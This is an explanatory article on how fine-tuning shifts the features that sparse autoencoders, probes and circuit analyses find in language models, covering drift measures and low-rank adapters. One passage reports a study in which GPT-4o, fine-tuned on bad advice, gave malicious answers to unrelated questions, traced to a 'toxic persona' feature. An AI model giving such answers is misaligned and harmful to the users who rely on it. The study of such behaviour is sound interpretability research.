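# Training constraints that keep neural network updates sparse, localized or aligned with known features

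## How fine-tuning can erode what researchers know about a model

Interpretability research studies which properties of the input a neural network represents and the steps by which it turns them into an output. Its findings describe the network as it was when researchers examined it. Developers usually keep training the network after that, adapting it to one new task after another, and each round can make earlier findings partly or wholly wrong. Several families of training methods limit how a network can change, so they might keep the findings true. But engineers devised many of these methods for other reasons, and the evidence that they preserve anything researchers can interpret is uneven.

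A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one input to the next. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for a particular input, so it changes with every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which much interpretability work examines. Gemma 3 1B, a small open language model from Google, has 26 layers, and its residual stream holds 1,152 numbers for every token at each layer.

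Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, describes supervised fine-tuning as collecting prompts x with desired responses y and adjusting the weights θ to lower −Σ log p_θ(y | x), which falls as the model gives the desired responses more probability. The update is the resulting change in the weights. The formula contains no term for the activations, so any internal arrangement that yields the desired responses scores as well as any other, including arrangements that no researcher has studied.

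### Features and superposition

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and because of them, researchers can't simply label a network neuron by neuron.

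Most work therefore studies features, which are properties of the input that a model represents. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, so an activation h is roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ is its strength on the given input. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have also found features that lie on curved surfaces or spread across several interacting subspaces.

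Representing features as directions is useful because a space has room for more directions than coordinates. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, since one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too, but this does little harm when features seldom occur together. An n-dimensional space holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost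 perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, would explain polysemantic neurons because features would have to share neurons. It remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

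To get the features back out, researchers train a second, much smaller network on the activations of the first. This is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. The underlying mathematics comes from decades of work in neuroscience and signal processing, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models. An SAE has two halves:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

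decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code z is far longer than the activation (Google's SAEs for Gemma 3 1B come with between 16,384 and 262,144 entries, against 1,152 dimensions), and each entry is a latent. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and together they form the dictionary. Training lowers

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' sizes, weighted by λ. Penalizing the number of nonzero latents would be more direct, but that number has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not reduce it. Designers usually fix the length of every dictionary direction at one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions, with no gain in sparsity. Even with fixed lengths, the penalty tends to make latents too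 small. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

A made-up example in two dimensions, with labels borrowed from Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, shows how the encoder and decoder work. Suppose the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0) for "citations in scientific papers", (0.6, 0.8) for "Arabic text" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "Hollywood". The model processes a footnote in an Arabic journal and produces the activation (2.6, 0.8). Let the encoder's rows be (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−1, 0.5), with all biases at zero. Multiplying these rows by the activation gives 2, 1 and −2.2, and ReLU turns the last into 0. The decoder then adds 2 × (1, 0) to 1 × (0.6, 0.8), which reconstructs (2.6, 0.8) exactly from two units of the citation direction and one of the Arabic direction.

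Another code, with 3.2 units of citation and 1 of Hollywood, rebuilds the activation just as well. But its latents sum to 4.2 instead of 3, so its loss is higher and training favours the first code. The first neuron's value is 2.6, which mixes citation and Arabic, so nobody could work out from that value alone how much of each was present.

### What counts as interpretable structure

An SAE learns a dictionary of directions, which researchers then have to label. They usually collect texts on which a latent's activation is high and texts on which it is low, and ask a language model what the first group has in common. They then test the label by having the language model use it to sort texts. Researchers use a labelled dictionary mainly to find concepts they had not thought to look for. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful for this, whereas simpler methods tend to do better when the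 concept is known in advance. On 113 classification tasks that they describe, classifiers trained on SAE latents failed to beat classifiers trained on the raw activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a label as a hypothesis about when a feature fires or what it does, and stresses that a feature can be useful for prediction or control without being part of the mechanism the model uses.

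A probe is a small classifier, often plain logistic regression, trained on a layer's activations to predict one chosen property, such as a word's part of speech or whether a request is malicious. Probes take little enough compute to run as monitors on a deployed model, and they help researchers locate the layer at which a piece of information becomes available.

A circuit is a set of model parts, such as features or attention heads (which move information between tokens), and the connections that carry information between them. In the best-known example, the induction circuit, two attention heads work together to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers trace circuits to explain how a model produces a particular behaviour and to predict what will happen if they disable a component.

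A module is a group of units that are densely connected to one another and sparsely connected to the rest of the network. If a network has modules, a researcher may be able to study one of them without understanding the whole network.

SAE dictionaries, probes, circuit diagrams and module boundaries each apply to one version of a model. Researchers train an SAE on activations from a frozen model, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, so its dictionary holds that model's directions. A probe uses a fixed list of weights to read a property from one layer's coordinates. If the property moves to another direction, the same weights measure something else. A circuit diagram refers to particular heads in particular layers, but the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training even if the algorithm stays the same. A module's boundary is a pattern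 in the weights, which an update can erase by strengthening connections across it.

### Losing the analysis while the model still works

Performance tests are poor at detecting this problem. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which one multiplies a model's word embeddings (its vectors for words) by an invertible matrix M, and multiplies the weights that follow by M⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so all outputs and benchmark scores stay the same, but the features a researcher had labelled now generally lie along different directions.

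Real fine-tunes are unlikely to do anything so drastic, but a small shift can cause similar harm. If a fine-tune turns the "Arabic text" direction in the Arabic footnote example from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), and later layers adjust to match, the activation becomes (2.8, 0.6). Its cosine similarity with the old activation (a measure of alignment that is 1 for identical directions) is 0.996. The old encoder now returns strengths of 2.35 and 0.75, though the true strengths are still 2 and 1. The old decoder rebuilds the new activation perfectly from these wrong strengths, so reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem either.

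Chopra saw a similar pattern in Gemma 3 1B, where raw activations stayed nearly parallel through fine-tuning while the codes from a frozen SAE diverged substantially. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports a milder effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, where fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of the SAE's latents. The mathematical argument shows that an analysis can fail without any visible sign, but researchers would have to measure how often this happens in practice.

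In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models for five rounds, each round on text that the previous version had written. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) from before the first round fitted each successive version worse than it fitted a control model that had trained on real text for just as long. The change was also detectable without the SAE, because by the fifth round the smaller model, Pythia-160M, had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 2.13 times that of its control.

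Refitting the tools after each fine-tune is a serious option, because training an SAE takes orders of magnitude less compute than training the language model did. When Gupte and colleagues continued training the old SAE on each new version of the model, they recovered most of the lost reconstruction quality. But in Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to the best one, two or five latents still did worse than the control's. Classifiers using all the latents did about as well as the control's, because the information was still there but spread over more latents. The larger model, Gemma-2-2B, showed no such lasting loss. Each model had only one training run, so it is hard to say which result is typical.

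Their explanation uses a linear autoencoder. If W holds the dictionary directions and Q is a rotation, then (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, so the dictionaries W and WQ reconstruct every activation identically but decompose it into different features. A refitted SAE can therefore reconstruct activations as well as the old one and still need new labels, and researchers also have to retrain the probes and retrace the circuits.

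### Where a constraint can act

A constraint on training is an attempt to avoid the damage rather than repair it. Developers can apply one in six places:

- The rank of the update. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, writes the update as the product of two thin matrices, so that it can push a layer's output only along a few directions.
- The choice of weights. The developer freezes most of the weights and trains a selected few.
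- The choice of feature directions. The developer builds the update out of directions from an SAE's dictionary, so that each trainable number belongs to a feature somebody can look up.
- A penalty on feature change. The developer adds a term to the loss that grows as features move, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) does with a frozen SAE that the finished model no longer needs.
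- Activations in place of weights. Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation while the model runs, h + αv, and leaves every weight as it was.
- The network's wiring. A connection cost penalises the number, size or length of connections during training, in the hope that modules will form.

People recommend these methods for three different purposes, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. A method saves memory by reducing how many numbers the developer has to train and store, but this doesn't limit the effect those numbers have. A rank-one update can be large, and its single direction can overlap with many labelled features.

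Preventing forgetting means preserving the model's ability to do its old tasks. The matrix M above makes the old labels useless without causing any forgetting. Conversely, if fine-tuning changes only the last layer, so that the model stops using some feature, the model loses a skill while an SAE on a middle layer stays exactly as accurate as it was.

To find out whether a model's structure is still readable after fine-tuning, researchers have to apply the old dictionary, probe or circuit to the new model and check whether it still gives correct answers. Memory use and scores on old tasks don't measure this.

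## Measuring how much structure a fine-tune has changed

The basic test compares a fine-tuned model with its anchor, the version whose features researchers have already labelled. They freeze an SAE trained on the anchor's activations, then run both models on the same texts and record the activations at one layer. For each token, the frozen encoder turns the anchor's activation vector h⁰ into a code z⁰, and the fine-tuned model's vector h¹ into a code z¹. Since the SAE is the same for both, any difference between the codes comes from the language model.

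### The measures

Latent cosine similarity compares the two codes for each token and averages the results:

cos(z⁰, z¹) = z⁰ · z¹ / (‖z⁰‖ ‖z¹‖)

Latents are never negative, so the value runs from 0, when the codes share no active latents, to 1. If both codes had the same number of active latents, all equally strong, the value would be the fraction of active latents they share. Researchers often also report the raw cosine, which applies the same formula to h⁰ and h¹.

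The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction. For activations h with mean h̄ and reconstructions ĥ,

FVU = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

No SAE perfectly reconstructs activations, even those of the model it was trained on, so the useful measure is the increase in FVU (fraction of variance unexplained) from the anchor to the fine-tune. FVU can exceed 1, which means the SAE's reconstructions are less accurate than guessing the mean activation.

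Feature overlap is the share of the anchor's active latents that are still active in the fine-tune. A feature flip is a latent that switches on or off between the anchor and the fine-tune. The flip rate is the average number of flips per token.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no SAE. Put the anchor's activations in the rows of a matrix X and the fine-tune's in the rows of Y, subtract the mean of each column, and compute

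CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A CKA of 1 means that the inputs are arranged relative to one another in the same way in both models, apart from overall scale. Rotating all the activations leaves CKA unchanged. But a rotation moves the feature directions, so a model can have a CKA of 1 with its anchor while the old dictionary is useless.

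The Arabic footnote example shows that these measures barely change when a feature turns slightly. The two latents went from 2 and 1 to 2.35 and 0.75, so one strength is now about 18% too high and the other 25% too low. Yet no latent flips, the overlap is 1, the reconstruction is exact and the latent cosine is 0.988.

### Gemma 3 1B after four fine-tunes

Chopra applied the procedure to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning a fresh copy on each of four tasks and updating all the weights. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MultiNLI dataset), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools in a fixed format. The first three had 2,000 training examples and 100 test examples each, while tool calling had only 50 and 13. The dictionaries came from Google's published SAEs for layers 7, 13 and 22.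 The table gives the raw cosine and then the latent cosine at the end of training, for dictionaries of 262,144 latents.

| Fine-tune | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

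The raw cosine never fell below 0.960. The latent cosine fell fast at first. On MultiNLI at layer 22, it was 0.740 after 400 examples and 0.557 after 2,000. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the same layer and doesn't explain the difference.) Chopra reports the same gap between raw and latent similarity with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents.

A vector can change substantially and still have a cosine of 0.96 with the original. If cos θ = 0.96, then sin θ = √(1 − 0.96²) = √0.0784 = 0.28, so the part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one has 28% of the new vector's length. The raw cosine can also stay high despite larger changes, because Chopra's formula doesn't subtract the mean activation first. Suppose every activation has a component of length 3 shared by all tokens and a perpendicular component of length 1 that varies by token. If a fine-tune leaves the shared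 component alone and turns the other by 53°, the cosine is still (9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96, even though the component that distinguishes tokens has changed a lot.

So the raw cosine probably overstates the model's stability, and the latent cosine may well understate it. These SAEs use JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent to zero until the encoder's score for it passes a learned threshold, and to the full score after that. With a threshold of 1, a rise in the score from 0.98 to 1.02 moves the latent from 0 to 1.02, a change about 25 times as large.

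Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much of the change in an SAE's code comes from such jumps in small Pythia models. Li set one latent at one layer to zero, continued the forward pass, and compared the next layer's code with that from an undisturbed run. In five pairs of TopK SAEs, the intervention changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the latents that entered or left the top k accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code on average. In an SAE with a plain ReLU, whose latents rise smoothly from zero, the latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5%.

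Li deleted single features rather than fine-tuning, and the large figures are for TopK, where the cutoff depends on the other latents' scores. These figures make it plausible that threshold crossings explain much of Chopra's drop to 0.557, but the share can't be calculated from them. It would take little work to measure the share by comparing the encoder's scores before the threshold, or by adding random vectors of the same length as the drift to the anchor's activations and checking how far the latent cosine falls. Chopra reports neither test. The size of the shift doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since in the table the tool-calling fine-tune moved layer 22 slightly further than the refusal fine-tune (0.976 against 0.980) yet kept a much higher latent cosine (0.873 against 0.707). Either the direction of the shift matters, or the tool-calling test texts, of which there were only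 13, have fewer latents near their thresholds.

To compute the flip rate, Chopra finds the main directions along which the differences h¹ − h⁰ vary, then pushes the anchor's activations along each direction by one standard deviation to see which latents change state. The flip rate therefore does not compare the two models' codes. For every direction that causes unusually many flips, Chopra lists the ten latents that flip most often. These lists help identify which features are exposed. Of the latents listed for layer 22, 25% in the mathematics fine-tune and 40% in the MultiNLI fine-tune had labels related to computer code, though neither task involves any.

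The length of a list of flipped latents is always ten times the number of directions flagged. Chopra concludes that safety training is unusual in disrupting early layers most, based on 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but those counts represent only three flagged directions and one. By latent cosine, the refusal fine-tune changed layer 22 much more than layer 7 (0.707 against 0.898), as the other fine-tunes did.

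### A dictionary that stopped working

Ordinary fine-tuning of an image model did damage that threshold effects can't explain. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. They trained it for ten passes through ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Their SAE had 2,048 latents, with exactly 16 active for each image.

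The SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 0.22 on the anchor to 1.28 on the fine-tuned model, so on the fine-tuned model it did worse than always predicting the mean activation. Feature overlap fell to 0.19, or about 3 of the 16 latents for a typical image. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the two models was 0.40. CKA doesn't use the SAE and is unaffected by rotation, uniform scaling or a constant shift, so this score shows that fine-tuning changed how the images' representations relate to one another.

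This fine-tune was vastly longer than any of Chopra's, so training length, rather than the difference between images and text, may explain the contrast between the two studies. Before building a more selective penalty from the SAE, Morelli and colleagues also trained a version that penalized how far each image's representation moved. This simple penalty kept CKA at 1.00 to two decimals and FVU at 0.23, but overlap was still only 0.67, so a third of the active latents had changed even though the model passed the other two tests almost perfectly.

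### Dictionaries that carry over

Earlier work gave reason to expect much less drift than this. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of base models and tested them on the chat models derived from those base models. They replaced the chat model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and measured how well the model predicted the next token. In Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, the base model's SAE did almost as well as one trained on the chat model. The gap was larger for reconstruction, where the base model's SAE left 39% of the chat model's activation variance unexplained, compared with 31% for the chat model's own SAE.

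Results for the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar. The method failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose chat and base versions have unusually different weights. It also failed on tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker that opens a text. These make up fewer than 1% of tokens, and Kissane and colleagues excluded them from most of their measurements. Their main test shows that the later layers can still use what the old dictionary reconstructs, but not that each latent still matches its label. They left the comparison of individual features to later work.

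*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about circuits. It studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of the things a text mentions, which improves when a model is fine-tuned on mathematics. Largely the same circuit performed the task before and after fine-tuning. When the researchers ran the original model's circuit inside the fine-tuned models, it outperformed the whole original model, mainly because the fine-tuned models handled information about position better. The circuit diagram still applied, but the signals passing through the circuit had changed, so a frozen SAE might have recorded the improvement as drift.

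Both results come from older models, and the circuit study covers a single ability. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran a newer test at much larger scale in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o on pre-training text, then applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on deliberately bad advice about subjects such as health and car repair. The fine-tuned models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. One latent, which the researchers labelled "toxic persona", was more active in every model that gave such answers. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them.

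So that direction had the same kind of effect before and after the fine-tune, which is stronger evidence that the feature survived than any similarity score. But Wang and colleagues were looking for such latents, taking the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and keeping the 10 that best controlled the behaviour. Some features clearly survived with their function intact, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the other 2.1 million did.

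Pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, is another way to test how well a dictionary still fits a model that has changed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports results for Gemma 3 1B, which is from the model family that Chopra used. Google's SAE had an FVU of 0.011 on the intact model. Removing half the weights with Wanda, a method that takes into account how strong each weight's input usually is, raised the FVU to 0.024. Removing the smallest half of the weights instead raised it to 0.077. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports a similar result for Wanda on Gemma 2 2B, where the original SAE performed nearly as well as one trained from scratch on the pruned model.

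An FVU of 0.077 would count as excellent in most studies, yet the average number of active latents per token in that model had dropped from 11.4 to 4.5. In Gemma 3 1B, an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well even when its code has changed heavily. This may reconcile Chopra's results with the reports of successful transfer, since people who say that SAEs transfer are mostly measuring reconstruction or prediction, while people who say that they don't are mostly measuring which latents are active. The second measurement is more relevant to whether feature labels still apply, because the labels are attached to latents.

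### Have the features moved or disappeared?

Even an FVU above 1 doesn't prove that a model has lost its features. In the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, two changes to the weights cancel out. The old SAE can then fail badly even though the model has kept every feature. Several checks can distinguish this case from a real loss of features.

The simplest method is to train a new SAE on the fine-tuned model. If it reconstructs the activations well with as few active latents as before, the model still has a sparse description. One can then look for the old features by checking which new latents fire on the same texts. A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is not sufficient, as Gupte and colleagues found when they refitted the SAE for Pythia-160M. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on a fine-tuned model had lower reconstruction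 error than SAEs trained on the base model but were far worse at detecting machine-written text.

Starting the new SAE from the old one makes matching easier, because latent 500 in the old dictionary remains latent 500 in the new one. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had fine-tuned to accept images. They computed the cosine between each latent's old and new decoder directions. The directions stayed closely aligned at every layer when they trained the SAE on text tokens alone, but those in the early layers rotated far from the originals when they trained it on image tokens.

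The design favours finding alignment, since an SAE that starts at the old directions and already fits well is likely to stay near them. It also doesn't separate changes in the model from changes in its inputs. The original language model never processed image tokens, and a dictionary can turn to fit new kinds of input even if the model treats old kinds as it always did. Naghashyar and colleagues describe about 5% of features as adapted to vision, but that share depends on their decision to count only the quarter of features that had turned the most.

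A more direct test for movement is to fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, h⁰ ≈ Ah¹ + c, on one set of texts and test it on another. If the old dictionary works on the mapped activations, a single linear map can undo the features' movement. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo et al., 2025) used such maps to transfer SAEs, probes and steering vectors between language models of different sizes. If this works between separately trained models, it ought to work between a model and its fine-tune, though the paper's experiments don't cover that case.

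A crosscoder does the fitting and the matching together. It is one dictionary fitted to two models, with a shared code and a separate decoder for each:

z = ReLU(E⁰h⁰ + E¹h¹ + b), ĥ⁰ = D⁰z, ĥ¹ = D¹z

Each latent then has one direction in the anchor and one in the fine-tune. If both are long and they point different ways, the feature has moved. If the fine-tune's direction has shrunk almost to nothing, the fine-tune has apparently stopped using the feature. The sparsity penalty in training can also shrink a direction that the model still uses, so an apparent loss needs to be confirmed another way.

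Probes can provide that confirmation when the property is known. A researcher applies the old probe to the new model, then trains a second probe on the new model's activations. If the old probe still works, nothing relevant has changed. If it fails and the new one works, the property has moved to another direction. If both fail, the layer no longer represents the property in a form that a simple classifier can read. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present, so the last check is to add or remove the feature's direction in each model and compare the effects on the output, as Wang and colleagues did.

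### How far to trust the dictionary itself

These measurements all use the anchor's dictionary as the standard, but dictionaries aren't stable enough for that. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random initial weights. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty had more features in common than TopK SAEs did.

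If a fresh SAE trained on a fine-tuned model shares 30% of its features with the old dictionary, the model may not have drifted at all, because SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts can also disagree. As a control, the researcher needs to train a second SAE on the anchor from a new random start, and should count as drift only the disagreement beyond what the control shows. A frozen SAE partly avoids this problem because it applies the same dictionary to both models, but another dictionary that is equally good on the anchor might give a different drift score. Chopra varied the width of the dictionary but not the random start.

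The instability is less of a problem than it looks from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording. They also tended to lie in regions of activation space that different SAEs found again but divided into different directions. It would make sense to report drift separately for stable features, and to compare whole regions where single directions are unreliable.

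The dictionary's width is also an arbitrary choice. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) cites work by Leask and colleagues showing that no set of basic features stays the same across dictionary widths. A wider dictionary may also split a general feature among narrower ones, so that a "mathematics" latent does not fire whenever an "algebra" latent does.

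Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often latents fail to fire on relevant text. They gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a latent fired, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many made the latent fire. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in a very wide SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 82 fired on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges called 79% of the new texts that had failed to trigger a latent indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider, which is a drawback of the 262,144-latent dictionaries that Chopra preferred for their cleaner features. A latent that fails to fire on a relevant text after a fine-tune may have been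 just as unreliable before it, so the same test should be run on the anchor first.

Testing so many latents also produces false positives. If a researcher tested 262,144 latents for a change in activity at the usual 5% significance level and none had changed, about 13,000 would still pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) adapts a statistical method to control such errors. The method gives each latent an artificial twin that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the task, then trains one classifier on all the latents and twins. A latent's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its twin's. An irrelevant latent is equally likely to have a positive or negative score, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance.

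Enkhbayar tested which of the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M predict whether a film review is positive or negative, with a cutoff set to keep the expected share of false discoveries at 10%. The test selected 129. The other three quarters are not necessarily noise or spurious correlation, as Enkhbayar describes them. A latent for citations in scientific papers, for example, could be real without predicting the mood of a film review. The 10% guarantee also depends on modelling the latents with a bell-shaped distribution, which poorly describes values that are often zero and never negative. Some correction for false discoveries is still necessary, and lists of features that a fine-tune has supposedly changed need it just as much.

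Labels can also mislead, because researchers usually write them from the texts on which a latent fires and then assume that the latent has a matching effect on the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a latent in Qwen3-1.7B labeled "AI self-disclaimer". Without intervention, the model disclaimed being human or having feelings in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. If the label described the latent's effect, adding more of its direction should have preserved these disclaimers, but at a high strength they disappeared. At half that strength, the model sometimes wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A similar latent in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, with fluent text written as "we" replacing the disclaimer.

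This also complicates the causal check for drift. If the fine-tune only made the layer's activations larger or smaller, the same added vector would have a weaker or stronger effect. A researcher who steers both models at a single strength might then see one give a disclaimer and the other speak as a philosopher, and conclude that the feature's role had changed, even though both models might respond identically over the full range of strengths. The comparison therefore has to cover several strengths, scaled to each model's typical activation size.

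## Limiting the update to a few directions with low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is probably the best-known constraint on fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *LoRA* to save memory. At the time, a fully fine-tuned copy of OpenAI's GPT-3 took up 350 GB, so a hundred specialised copies would have needed 35 TB. With LoRA, each extra task could take as little as 35 MB. LoRA also limits each weight matrix's update to a few directions, but this protects features less than one might expect from so few directions.

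### How LoRA builds an update

Take a weight matrix W₀ that turns an input x of k numbers into an output h of d numbers. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns:

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

The developer chooses the rank r and the scaling constant α. If a₁, …, a_r are the rows of A and b₁, …, b_r the columns of B, then

BAx = (a₁·x)b₁ + … + (a_r·x)b_r

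The adapter takes the dot product of the input with each row of A, then adds the matching column of B to the output, scaled by the result. A therefore determines which inputs trigger the change. Whatever the training data, this matrix's output can only shift within the space that B's columns span.

Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). If W₀ is 2,304 by 2,304, full fine-tuning trains all 5,308,416 of its entries. At rank 16, B and A have 2,304 × 16 = 36,864 entries each. Together they have 73,728, which is 1.4% of the number in W₀.

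Training starts with A random and B at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) derive the first step of plain gradient descent. If full fine-tuning would change W₀ by −ηG, where G is the gradient and η the learning rate, LoRA changes it by −η(α/r)²GA₀ᵀA₀. The factor A₀ᵀA₀ removes every input direction outside the r directions spanned by A's initial rows. The random initialization therefore determines which inputs the first update affects, and training adjusts A from the second step on.

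Very low ranks can be enough. Hu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3. At rank 1, the model scored 73.4% on turning questions into database queries and 91.3% on MultiNLI, compared with 73.5% and 91.4% at rank 64. They also compared a rank-4 update with the matrix it modified. The original matrix had a size (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of 0.32 along the update's directions, 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along its own four strongest directions. The update had a size of 6.91, about 21 times 0.32. So the update strengthened something the model was already doing weakly, which suggests that LoRA draws on existing structure, but it also greatly changed the balance of that structure.

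### One direction overlaps with many features

A rank-1 adapter adds multiples of a single direction b to a layer's output. If wᵢ is the sparse autoencoder's encoder row for latent i, adding cb changes that latent's score by c(wᵢ·b). Any nonzero c therefore changes the score of every latent whose row is not exactly perpendicular to b.

In the Arabic footnote example, a rank-one update can change both active features. The encoder's rows for citations and Arabic were (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), so the activation (2.6, 0.8) gave strengths of 2 and 1. If an adapter adds (0, 0.4) to that activation, the citation strength falls by 0.3 to 1.7 and the Arabic strength rises by 0.5 to 1.5.

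In 2,304 dimensions each overlap is much smaller. The squared dot products of a unit vector with 2,304 mutually perpendicular unit vectors add up to 1, so they average 1/2,304, and a typical dot product has a size of 1/48, or about 0.02. Overlaps with randomly chosen directions have the same typical size and are almost never exactly zero. If the encoder's 16,384 rows were unit vectors pointing in random directions, about 270 of them would overlap with b by more than 0.05. Adding 10 units of b would then change those 270 latents' scores by more than 0.5 and the others by less. Most latents are far below their thresholds on any given token and would stay at zero, but some of those near a threshold would switch on or off. A developer could take b from the dictionary, as methods that build adapters from known features do, but in ordinary training b is adjusted only to lower the loss.

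LoRA also doesn't limit the update to particular inputs. It has no threshold below which the adapter is inactive, and a·x is almost never exactly zero, so an adapter trained on mathematics also adds a small multiple of b when the model processes a recipe. Developers also tend to adapt several matrices in every layer. Because the layers are nonlinear, the combined change later in the network need not lie along any column of any B.

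### Intruder dimensions

The weights themselves also show that LoRA does more than make small corrections. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple operations:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The uᵢ are perpendicular to one another, as are the vᵢ, and the terms run from the largest σᵢ to the smallest.

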